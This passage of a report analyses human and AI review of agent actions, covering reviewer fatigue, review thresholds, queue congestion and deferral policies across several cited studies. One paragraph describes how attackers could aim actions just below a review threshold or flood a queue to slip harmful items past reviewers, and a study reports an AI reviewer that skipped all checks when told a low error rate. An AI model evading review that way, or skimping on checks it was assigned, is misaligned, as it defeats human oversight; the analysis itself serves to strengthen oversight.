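The table assumes a perfect reviewer. Under that assumption, reviewing all 125 actions costs 73, compared with 1,810 for letting them all through. If every action is either safe or should be blocked, review is worthwhile when the chance that an action should be blocked exceeds 2 percent. The scores were rarely good enough to rule out a chance that high. With Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as the scorer, the lowest-cost threshold sent every action to the reviewer. With the stronger Claude Sonnet, a few actions could skip review.

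Turan then replaces the perfect reviewer with one who tires. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C)),

where load is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then drops by 2 percentage points per review until it reaches 20 percent at the 65th, where it stays.

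The next table shows the share of the 83 dangerous actions (those that need approval or should be blocked) that go ahead because nobody reviewed them or the reviewer missed them.

| Capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

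So when the reviewer tires, the threshold that has the lowest expected cost with a perfect reviewer lets more danger through than a higher one. If the misses are a typical mix of the two dangerous kinds, reviewing everything at a capacity of 25 would add roughly 1,030 in missed danger to the expected cost of 73.

### What follows from the assumed curve

A calculation by hand comes close to Turan's figures for full review. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer misses nothing in the first 25 reviews. Over the next 40, the miss rate climbs from 2 to 80 percent and averages 41 percent. For the last 60, it stays at 80 percent. If dangerous actions are spread evenly through the session, the share missed is

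(25 × 0 + 40 × 0.41 + 60 × 0.8)/125 = 64.4/125,

or about 52 percent. The same method gives 61 percent for a capacity of 10 and 36 percent for a capacity of 50. Turan's figures are 3 to 8 points higher, which would make sense if the dangerous actions tended to come late in the simulated session.

The hand calculation uses only the formula, and Turan attributes the result to the assumed fatigue. With any constant catch rate above zero, full review would always let the least danger through. The larger safe share at a capacity of 50 also comes from the formula.

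The benefit of a shorter queue depends on reasonably good risk scores as well as on the curve. With a capacity of 25 and an even spread, the reviewer catches about 64 percent of the dangerous actions in a queue of 80 and 48 percent in a queue of 125. The shorter queue therefore stops more dangerous actions only if it contains at least 63 of the 83. Choosing 80 actions at random would include about 53.

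The order of the actions also matters because, in Turan's model, a review makes the reviewer worse only at later reviews. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, reviewing the rest afterwards would not harm the earlier decisions and would still catch a fifth of the danger in the remaining actions. Full review would then be the safest choice, though it might not be worth the reviewer's time. Most of this reordering is impossible when an agent needs an answer before it can continue.

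Some of the simulation's assumptions overstate how well reviewers perform. It assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17 percent of planted commands early in a session. Turan therefore treats the simulated amounts of danger as lower bounds and relies only on the shape of the result. The simulation also makes catch rates depend only on load, so it leaves out any effect of the base rate. That effect would be hard to study with these actions because two thirds of them are dangerous.

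Even that share depends on who labels the actions. Turan had a language model label them in the role of three reviewers. The cautious one called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87, which would put the base rate at 64 percent by the first set of labels and 30 percent by the second. The three agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A catch rate measured against one person's labels would therefore partly measure whether the reviewer shares that person's tolerance for risk.

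### A policy that counts the reviewer's workload

In Zhang and colleagues' system, FALCON, the decision to involve a person can change during a session. For each image in a sequence of 100 or 200, FALCON either uses an AI's classification or asks a simulated expert. It is designed to get as many images right as possible.

The expert warms up and then tires. If n is the number of images the expert has judged so far, accuracy up to the peak at n₁ is

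w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (n/n₁)²,

and after the peak it is

w_base + (w_peak − w_base)/(1 + e^(k(n − n₂))).

Here w₀ is the starting accuracy, w_peak the highest and w_base the lowest. The decline is half complete at n₂, and k sets its steepness. With one of their parameter sets and a session of 200 images, the expert's accuracy starts at 90 percent, reaches 100 percent after 10 images, and falls to 85 percent after 75 and about 72 percent after 100.

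FALCON keeps a running count, n, of the images sent to the expert. The expert recovers between sessions but not during them. A neural network receives each image and the current count, and learns by trial and error when to send an image to the expert. Because each referral raises the count, the network can learn to avoid sending easy images when doing so could reduce accuracy on hard ones later.

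The designer also sets lower and upper limits on the share of images the expert reviews, for example 55 and 65 percent. During training, a penalty grows whenever the system goes outside these limits. FALCON therefore selects which images the expert should see, and when, for a given amount of review, but it doesn't determine how much human review is best.

Zhang and colleagues compare FALCON with four methods that assume constant expert accuracy. The scores below are accuracy averaged over every possible division of the work, from all human to all AI.

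| Images | FALCON | Best constant-accuracy method |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Colon tissue | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Photos sorted by emotion | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| Mouse bone | 86.1 | 84.6 |

The advantage is larger when the expert tires faster. When every method had trained on the fatigue curve used in the test, the advantage on everyday objects was 0.8 points with an expert who stayed accurate, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. When the methods had not trained on that curve, the advantages were 2.5, 4.6 and 4.2 points, so the trend was less regular.

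Zhang and colleagues gave one of the older methods the same kind of memory for the sequence of past images as FALCON, but kept that method's usual training. The added memory improved its results when the expert handled few images and worsened them when the expert handled many. FALCON did better than this version however the work was divided, apparently because its training accounts for the effect of each request on later ones.

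Dividing the images between the expert and the AI was more accurate than leaving them all to either one when the expert tired at a normal or rapid rate, but not when the expert stayed accurate. As in Turan's simulation, the best amount of review is below the maximum because the researchers built in fatigue.

### Why no single threshold is best all session

One reason to change the threshold during a session is that the reviewer's accuracy changes. Mou and colleagues prove that when an expert's accuracy drifts over time, the best rule is to consult the expert whenever their current chance of being right is at least as high as the AI's. Fewer cases meet that condition as the expert tires. The same approach for a review threshold is to use the reviewer's current catch rate as h in the cut-off c/(hL). With L = $1,000 and c = $5, the cut-off is about 0.56 percent when the reviewer catches 90 percent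 of harm and 2.5 percent when they catch 20 percent.

Another reason applies when reviews cause the fatigue, because an early review then makes many later ones less accurate, while the last review of the day affects none. An operator should therefore be choosier early on than the reviewer's current accuracy alone would suggest.

Suppose two actions arrive, one after the other. Each is equally likely to have a 10 percent or a 2 percent chance of harm. The reviewer catches 90 percent of harm in a first review but only 20 percent in a second. The costs are the same as above.

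| Rule | Average saving per pair of actions |
|---|---|
| Review every action | $56.00 |
| Review only 10 percent actions | $67.50 |
| Take account of load and of what is still to come | $70.75 |

The last rule reviews every 10 percent action. It lets a 2 percent action through if another action is still to come, because the review would bring only $13 and reduce the expected saving on the next action by $41.50. If the 2 percent action is the last one, the rule reviews it when the reviewer is fresh but not when the reviewer is tired. A single threshold can't do this because it treats all 2 percent actions alike.

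In general, let J(n) be the expected saving from the rest of the session when the reviewer has already done n reviews. The operator should send an action to review if

p × h(n) × L − c > J(n) − J(n + 1).

The right side is the future saving lost by sending one more action for review, much like the extra term in the condition for the joint optimum. It shrinks to zero at the end of the session. During a warm-up it can be negative, and sending the reviewer some actions just for practice is then worthwhile.

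The gain in this example is only about 5 percent over the better fixed threshold. Mou and colleagues found gains of similar size with accuracy curves from three real image annotators, where their time-aware systems were 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance. In these tests, the annotators' accuracy depended on an image's position in the sequence, not on how many images they had received, so the system could respond to fatigue but not cause it.

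A changing threshold also requires an estimate of the reviewer's current accuracy. Mou and colleagues found that a learned pattern of decline was mostly enough, and that withholding all feedback about the expert's answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. However, they point out that feedback can't show that the expert has recovered if the system has nearly stopped asking the expert.

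### Whether real experts follow such curves

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on one curve from real people, taken from a 1997 study in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 mammograms. FALCON again did best, but only the decline came from the radiologists. The expert was still simulated, and the images were of colon tissue, not mammograms. The simulated expert makes errors at random, however hard an image is, and every image adds the same amount of fatigue.

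A much larger set of mammogram data shows no such decline. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* covers 360 experts and more than a million women. Neither the number of cancers found per thousand women nor the share of cancers found changed as experts read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. If the trend were steady, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval would mean a fall of about 11 percent in the odds of detection over 100 women, which is smaller than the fall the 1997 figures imply.

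These experts may have taken breaks when they felt tired, which would hide some fatigue. They are also specialists doing their normal job, unlike a programmer interrupted by permission prompts. Still, the result is a good reason not to apply a fatigue curve from one kind of work to another. If a reviewer's accuracy stays flat for 200 items, a policy trained on a steep curve would hold back cases that the reviewer could have judged well.

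### Measuring accuracy at each AI score

A designer can measure how well people do, instead of assuming a curve, and choose the policy from that. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky do this for fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). An AI gives the probability x that a statement is true, and they measure V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when shown x. They call V a "sufficient statistic" because, under their assumptions, it contains everything the designer needs to know about the people.

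If the AI assigns a statement an 80 percent chance of being true and calls it true, it will be right 80 percent of the time. If that is more than V(0.8), the AI should decide. Otherwise, a person should decide.

In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people recruited online each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, with probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could search the web and earned more for correct answers. They were right 73.5 percent of the time, and the AI 73.3 percent. People did better than the AI where it was unsure, with 62 percent correct when its probability was 50 percent, and worse where it was confident. The best policy was to use the AI's answer when its probability was below 33 or above 69 percent and leave the rest to people.

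A second stage tested five policies on 2,000 other people.

| Who decides | Do people see the AI's probability? | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Yes | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | Yes | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | Only as one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | No | 67.3% | 68.9% |

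The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points, which is impressive for the four policies that Agarwal and colleagues had not tried before (people had already seen the full probabilities in the first stage). The two closest predictions were also the easiest, because the AI decides more than half the statements under those policies and its accuracy on them is known in advance. The largest error probably arose because statements that the AI is sure about are also easier for people, and V doesn't capture this when people can't see the probability.

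### What the fact-checking experiment leaves untested

Agarwal and colleagues assume that the curve V stays the same when the AI decides a different share of cases. Their model lets people respond to that share in one way. When people don't see a probability for each statement, they learn what fraction of the statements they receive is true, which depends on which statements the AI has kept. They then move to a different point on the same curve.

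Suppose the AI decides every statement it considers more than 58 percent likely to be true and passes the rest to people without showing them a probability. Agarwal and colleagues predict that people would get 65.3 percent of those right. Using people's accuracy on the same statements when they judge everything would give a prediction of 61.2 percent. Agarwal and colleagues' model therefore includes part of the effect of the base rate, but it has no term for volume. In the model, people who see the probability for each statement are equally accurate at a given probability whether they judge ten statements a day or a thousand.

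The second stage couldn't show an effect of volume, because everyone judged eight statements under each policy, no matter how many the AI would have decided. In a real organisation, the best policy would more than halve the number of statements sent to people. The order of the policies was random, and comparing only the policy each person saw first gave similar results. Accuracy changed little over the 30 or 40 statements, but Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 prompts.

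Review volume differed only between the stages. People who saw every probability were right 73.5 percent of the time when they judged 30 statements in all, and 72.3 percent when they judged 40. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the second stage used different people, who also had to switch between policies, so this is weak evidence that the longer session made people less accurate.

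The base rate hardly varied either. About 65 percent of all statements were true, compared with 57 percent of those left for people to judge without a probability when the AI decided the rest. The best criterion depends on the log-odds of the base rate, and this difference in log-odds is about a third as large as the change from 8 to 2.75 percent in the four-group example. True and false statements were both common throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people look for one harmful action in a hundred.

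The assumption of a fixed curve matters more when Agarwal and colleagues replace GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. They reuse the curve from 2024 and run no new test on people. The share of statements that should go to a person falls from 45.5 to 13.9 percent, and the gain from involving people at all falls from 2.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Dividing that gain by the share that people judge gives about 3 points. If people were that much less accurate on those statements than the old curve predicts, involving them would bring no gain. Measuring V again at the new volume would show whether judging fewer statements keeps people more alert or leaves them out of practice.

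## Review queues in which time runs short

A reviewer who never tires can still miss more harm when the queue grows, because each item gets less time. In an eight-hour day, 100 reviews leave almost five minutes for each, 500 leave just under a minute, and 2,000 leave 14 seconds. If the reviewer still spends five minutes on each item, the others wait longer.

*Gatekeeping under Congestion* (Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes, 2020) studied more than 350,000 visits to an emergency department, where doctors decide whether to admit patients or send them home. The doctors made more errors when the department was congested. Plausible reasons include lack of time, interruptions and tiredness.

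### How a threshold fills the queue

*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, notes that an operator can't set the rule for sending actions to human review independently of the number of reviewers, because the rule determines how fast actions join the queue. It uses a standard queueing model with random arrivals and review times. Suppose one reviewer takes five minutes per action on average, and so can handle 12 an hour. If 10 actions an hour arrive, the average wait is 25 minutes. If 11 arrive, it is 55 minutes, and at 12 or more the queue grows without limit.

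*SARC* treats review as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the period in which someone could still reverse the action. If no reviewer can get to an action in time, the system must deny it. A threshold low enough to overload reviewers therefore causes false rejections. If the system approved late actions instead, the same overload would cause misses.

### When to stop checking one item

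A reviewer can often look further into an item, but this keeps the others waiting. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, work out the best policy for someone who runs a series of imperfect tests on each customer while more customers arrive. After each test, the tester updates the probability that the customer is of a given type, such as having a disease. Under the best policy, testing continues as long as this probability lies within an interval that shrinks as congestion grows.

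Suppose approving a harmful item costs $1,000 and rejecting a harmless one costs $100. A reviewer who has to decide at once should then approve an item if its probability of harm, p, is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. Suppose also that each check is right 80 percent of the time. For an item below 9 percent, approving now loses $1,000 × p on average. Following the result of one more check loses 200p dollars from harmful items that the check clears and 20(1 − p) dollars from harmless ones that it flags, so the check saves 820p − 20 dollars. For an item above 9 percent, which the reviewer would otherwise reject, the check saves 80 − 280p dollars.

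If each check delays every waiting item at a cost of $4 per item, the interval depends on the queue as follows.

| Items waiting | Cost of one more check | Check again if the probability of harm is between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | 2.9% and 27.1% |
| 5 | $20 | 4.9% and 21.4% |
| 10 | $40 | 7.3% and 14.3% |
| 14 | $56 | (never) |

These figures look only one check ahead, whereas the full policy also counts the value of any later checks.

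The most surprising result is that the tester should sometimes choose the diagnosis that the test results contradict. Suppose an item starts with a 2 percent probability of harm and the first check flags it, which raises the probability to 7.5 percent. The reviewer should check it again if ten items are waiting but approve it if eleven are, even though the only evidence so far points to harm. The catch rate falls as the queue grows, although the reviewer is as skilled as before and makes the best decision each time.

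Without congestion, the base rate affects the starting probability but not when to stop. With congestion, Alizamir and colleagues find that the interval shrinks as the base rate approaches the point of indifference, which is 9 percent in the example. This is probably because the waiting cases are then the hardest to call, so time spent on them is worth more. In the four-group example, adding group C lowers the base rate from 8 to 2.75 percent, further from 9 percent. With the costs assumed here, that change alone would favour longer checks, but the longer queue favours shorter ones.

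Under some further conditions, the interval also shrinks with each test done, so the tester should accept more doubt about a case that has already taken a lot of time. All of these results depend on congestion.

### How people respond to a queue

*Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Kremer and de Véricourt, 2023) reports laboratory experiments on this kind of policy. Participants could gather more information to improve a diagnosis, but this could take time and let cases build up. The best policy sometimes required them to decide without any test, or to stop waiting for a result.

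Participants responded to congestion, but not enough. They stopped too early when few cases were waiting and too late when many were. As a result, their diagnoses were less accurate and their congestion costs were higher than under the best policy.

In the example above, a reviewer can cause both problems by always acting as if five items were waiting. When only one item is waiting, the reviewer approves an item with a 4 percent probability of harm, although checking it would cost $4 and save $12.80. When ten are waiting, the reviewer checks an item with a 6 percent probability of harm, which saves $29.20 but costs $40 in delay.

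If reviewers of AI agents behave like this, lowering a threshold would reduce their catch rate less than the theory predicts but lengthen the queue more. An operator who measured only accuracy would underestimate the damage. Raising the threshold might also help less than expected, because reviewers might not use all the time it frees. That would fit the results at Johns Hopkins Bayview, where removing over a third of medication alerts did little to improve how people handled the rest. However, the study didn't measure how long anyone spent on an alert.

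### The loop between checking and waiting

In the examples so far, the cost of delay is given. In *Queue & AI*, it depends on how much checking the reviewers do. They handle drafts written by an AI, and a quick look at each draft gives them a probability π that it contains an error. They then choose how many hours, r, to spend checking it, so as to minimise

θ × r + K × π × e^(−κr).

Here θ is the cost of an hour of reviewer time, K is the loss from an error that escapes, and κ is how quickly checking finds errors. The first term is the cost of checking and the second is the expected loss from errors that remain. The reviewer should check a draft only if π is above

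π* = θ/(κK).

This threshold rises when time is more valuable, and falls when errors do more harm or are easier to find. It closely resembles the fixed-accuracy rule's cut-off, c/(hL). A draft above the threshold gets ln(π/π*)/κ hours, so riskier drafts get more time. Every checked draft therefore has the same remaining risk after review, π*, and the catch rate for drafts with initial risk π is 1 − π*/π.

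The checking rule determines the average time per draft, τ, which also includes the time spent repairing errors that escaped. Let λ be the number of drafts per hour, S the average squared time per draft, and w the cost of keeping one draft waiting for an hour. For a team that can do one hour of work per hour, the cost of reviewer time works out as

θ = w × λ³ × S / (2(1 − λτ)²).

As the team approaches full capacity, 1 − λτ approaches zero and the cost of time, θ, rises steeply. A higher θ raises π* and shortens the checks. Shorter checks reduce the checking load, which lowers θ again, but they also let through more errors, which come back as repairs. At an equilibrium, the θ that reviewers assume equals the θ that their checking produces.

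In the paper's numerical example, risky drafts become more common while the number of drafts stays the same. The equilibrium θ rises from 0.426 to 1.316, and π* rises from 10.6 to 32.9 percent. Review time for a draft with a 50 percent chance of an error falls from 46 to 13 minutes, and the catch rate for such drafts falls from 79 to 34 percent. Reviewers stop checking drafts with a 20 percent chance of an error. In practice, the busiest periods often bring the riskiest work too, so reviewers may scrutinize drafts less when scrutiny is most useful.

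The same equations show what happens when the number of drafts rises. Suppose every draft has a 20 percent chance of an error and the example's other settings stay the same (κ = 2, K = 2, w = 0.5, and an average of 1.5 hours to repair an error).

| Drafts per 100 hours | Checking time per draft | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 33 minutes | 66% | 10.0 | 5.0 |
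| 100 | 15 minutes | 39% | 7.7 | 12.3 |

The reviewers catch fewer errors in total when they receive more drafts, even though the extra drafts are as risky as the others. If the operator had let the extra 25 drafts go ahead unchecked, 10 errors would have escaped instead of 12.3, assuming that another team repaired the additional five. As in the four-group example, more review lets more harm through, but here the cause is lack of time rather than fatigue.

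*Queue & AI* states that such an equilibrium exists "under fairly general assumptions", citing Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but doesn't list the assumptions or give a proof. There may be more than one equilibrium, in which case the paper reports the smallest stable one, on the expectation that a lightly loaded team would reach it. The paper leaves out how reviewers adjust over time, so it doesn't prove that they will reach an equilibrium or show which one they would reach from another starting point.

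The 75-draft case has a single equilibrium, at 33 minutes per draft, but reviewers can fail to settle there. Suppose they start at 29 minutes and then set each period's checking time from the previous period's waiting cost. Their checking times would be 29, 38, 25, 43, 12, 52 and 0 minutes, and would then keep alternating between 52 and 0. Like the manager who keeps adding and dropping group C, they overreact to conditions that their last decision created. Adjusting in small steps would prevent these swings, as it did for the manager. The equilibrium is stable with 100 drafts.

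### Sending fewer items to a busy queue

A fixed review threshold sends reviewers too many posts at some times and too few at others. The threshold could instead rise automatically when the queue is long, so that reviewers never have to rush. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes a rule of this kind for social media. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million a month for each reviewer, so people can look at only a tiny fraction.

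Their rule estimates the loss that a review could prevent by multiplying the expected loss per period from relying on the AI's decision by how long people will keep viewing the post. It sends the post to review if this loss, multiplied by a fixed weight, exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. For example, if the loss is 2 and the weight is 5, the post goes to review only when fewer than 10 posts of that type are waiting.

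Lykouris and Weng prove that the rule does well even when arrivals and staffing fluctuate. They compare its average loss with that of an ideal policy under the same staffing limits. Their upper bound on the extra loss grows with the square root of the longest time a post stays in view, so it doubles when that time quadruples. If the platform relies only on the AI or only on people, the extra loss can grow in direct proportion to that time.

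In this model, the queue affects which posts get reviewed and how late, but not how accurately, because reviewers always see the truth. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) also assumes perfect reviewers, and suggests further research on accuracy that falls as the backlog grows. If reviewers hurried when the queue was long, the number of waiting posts would understate the harm of adding another. A smaller weight would partly correct for this by sending fewer posts to review.

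Any predictable threshold can also help someone avoid review. *Queue & AI* warns that attackers may learn which cases get little scrutiny and aim just below the threshold, and suggests making some checks random. If the threshold rises as the queue grows, an attacker might also flood the queue with harmless but suspicious-looking items to get a harmful one through.

Hiring more reviewers doesn't always shorten a queue. *Design and Analysis of Diagnostic Service Centers* models telephone lines that advise patients. The patients decide whether to call based on how accurate they expect the advice to be and how long they expect to wait. In this model, adding capacity can increase congestion. Something similar could happen wherever an agent's users choose how often to ask for a review.

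### An AI reviewer that checks everything or nothing

In *Queue & AI*, checking time falls gradually to zero as the cost of time rises. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives a similar rule, in which checking time depends on the logarithm of the error rate, and tests it on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer received short briefs, each with nine financial figures about three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some briefs and none in the others. The reviewer could look up the figures one at a time in the companies' quarterly reports.

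The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, which is better than checking none if the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5 percent. In 120 of the study's 540 sessions, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and varied it between reviews.

The reviewer checked either none or all of the nine figures in 96 percent of these 120 reviews. When the stated error rate was 2 percent, it checked none in about three quarters of the reviews. At 5 percent, it checked all nine in 54 percent of the reviews, and at 10 percent or more it always checked all nine. So it switched from usually checking nothing to usually checking everything between 2 and 5 percent, near the calculated break-even point.

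With a switch like this, a lower error rate can let more errors through. Out of 1,000 briefs with an error rate of 10 percent, 100 contain an error, and the reviewer would catch all of them, because nine lookups caught every planted error. At 5 percent, only 50 contain an error, but if the reviewer checks nothing in 46 percent of cases, about 23 errors get through. A reviewer that switched exactly at 4.5 percent would catch all 50 errors per 1,000 briefs at 5 percent and none of the 40 at 4 percent.

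Suppose this second reviewer receives 1,000 briefs with an error rate of 5 percent, while another 500 with an error rate of 2 percent go ahead unchecked. Ten errors escape. The operator then lowers the threshold so that all 1,500 go to review, and tells the reviewer the new average error rate, 4 percent. The reviewer stops checking, and all 60 errors escape. The total time lost to checking and escaped errors rises from 33,000 to 36,000 minutes. Yet the reviewer has followed its instructions correctly, since checking all 1,500 briefs would take 40,500 minutes. The operator could avoid the problem by stating the error rate for each group, so that the reviewer would check the first 1,000 and skip the rest.

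The operator could not predict this from the catch rate at 5 percent. Measurements at 10 and 5 percent would both give a catch rate of 100 percent, so the estimated slope would be zero up to the point where checking stops.

A longer queue could also make reviewers stop checking. If it raised the time lost to a lookup from 3 to 4 minutes, the break-even error rate would rise from 4.5 to 6 percent, and a reviewer told that the error rate was 5 percent would stop checking. A lower threshold can therefore discourage checking both by lengthening the queue and by lowering the error rate. However, Lijo's experiment had no queue, and the time lost to a lookup never changed.

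Partial checks would make the switch between full checking and no checking less abrupt. In a separate test with 25 faulty briefs for each number of lookups, one lookup caught 32 percent of the errors and three caught 48 percent. At an error rate of 5 percent, the expected total time, including time lost to missed errors, is 23.4 minutes with one lookup, 27 with a full check and 30 with no check. Among the options tested, total time would be lowest if reviewers checked nothing below an error rate of about 1.6 percent, one figure between 1.6 and 5.9 percent, and everything above that. As the error rate fell, the catch rate would drop from 100 to 32 percent at the upper limit and from 32 percent to zero at the lower one, rather than from 100 percent to zero in a single step.

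Lijo also tested what happens when the reviewer is told the wrong error rate. In 40 reviews, the reviewer was told the rate was 3 percent when it was actually 30 percent. It made no lookups in 29 of them, and a wrong figure escaped in 9. When it was told the true rate for the same briefs, it caught every error. Keeping the 3 percent figure but adding an instruction to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

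All 16 errors escaped because the reviewer didn't look up a line that would have exposed them. In all 20 reviews where it did look up such a line, it corrected the wrong figure. Its ability to recognise an error seems to have stayed the same, so telling it the correct error rate might improve its catch rate more than giving it a more capable model would.

The switch may be specific to this setup. Lijo tested one model, wrote the costs into its instructions, and used planted errors that may be easier to find than natural ones. The experiment does not directly show how people would behave, since they seldom know an exact error rate or the cost of each check. If people respond to error rates as weakly as Kremer and de Véricourt's participants responded to congestion, their checking would probably decline more gradually.
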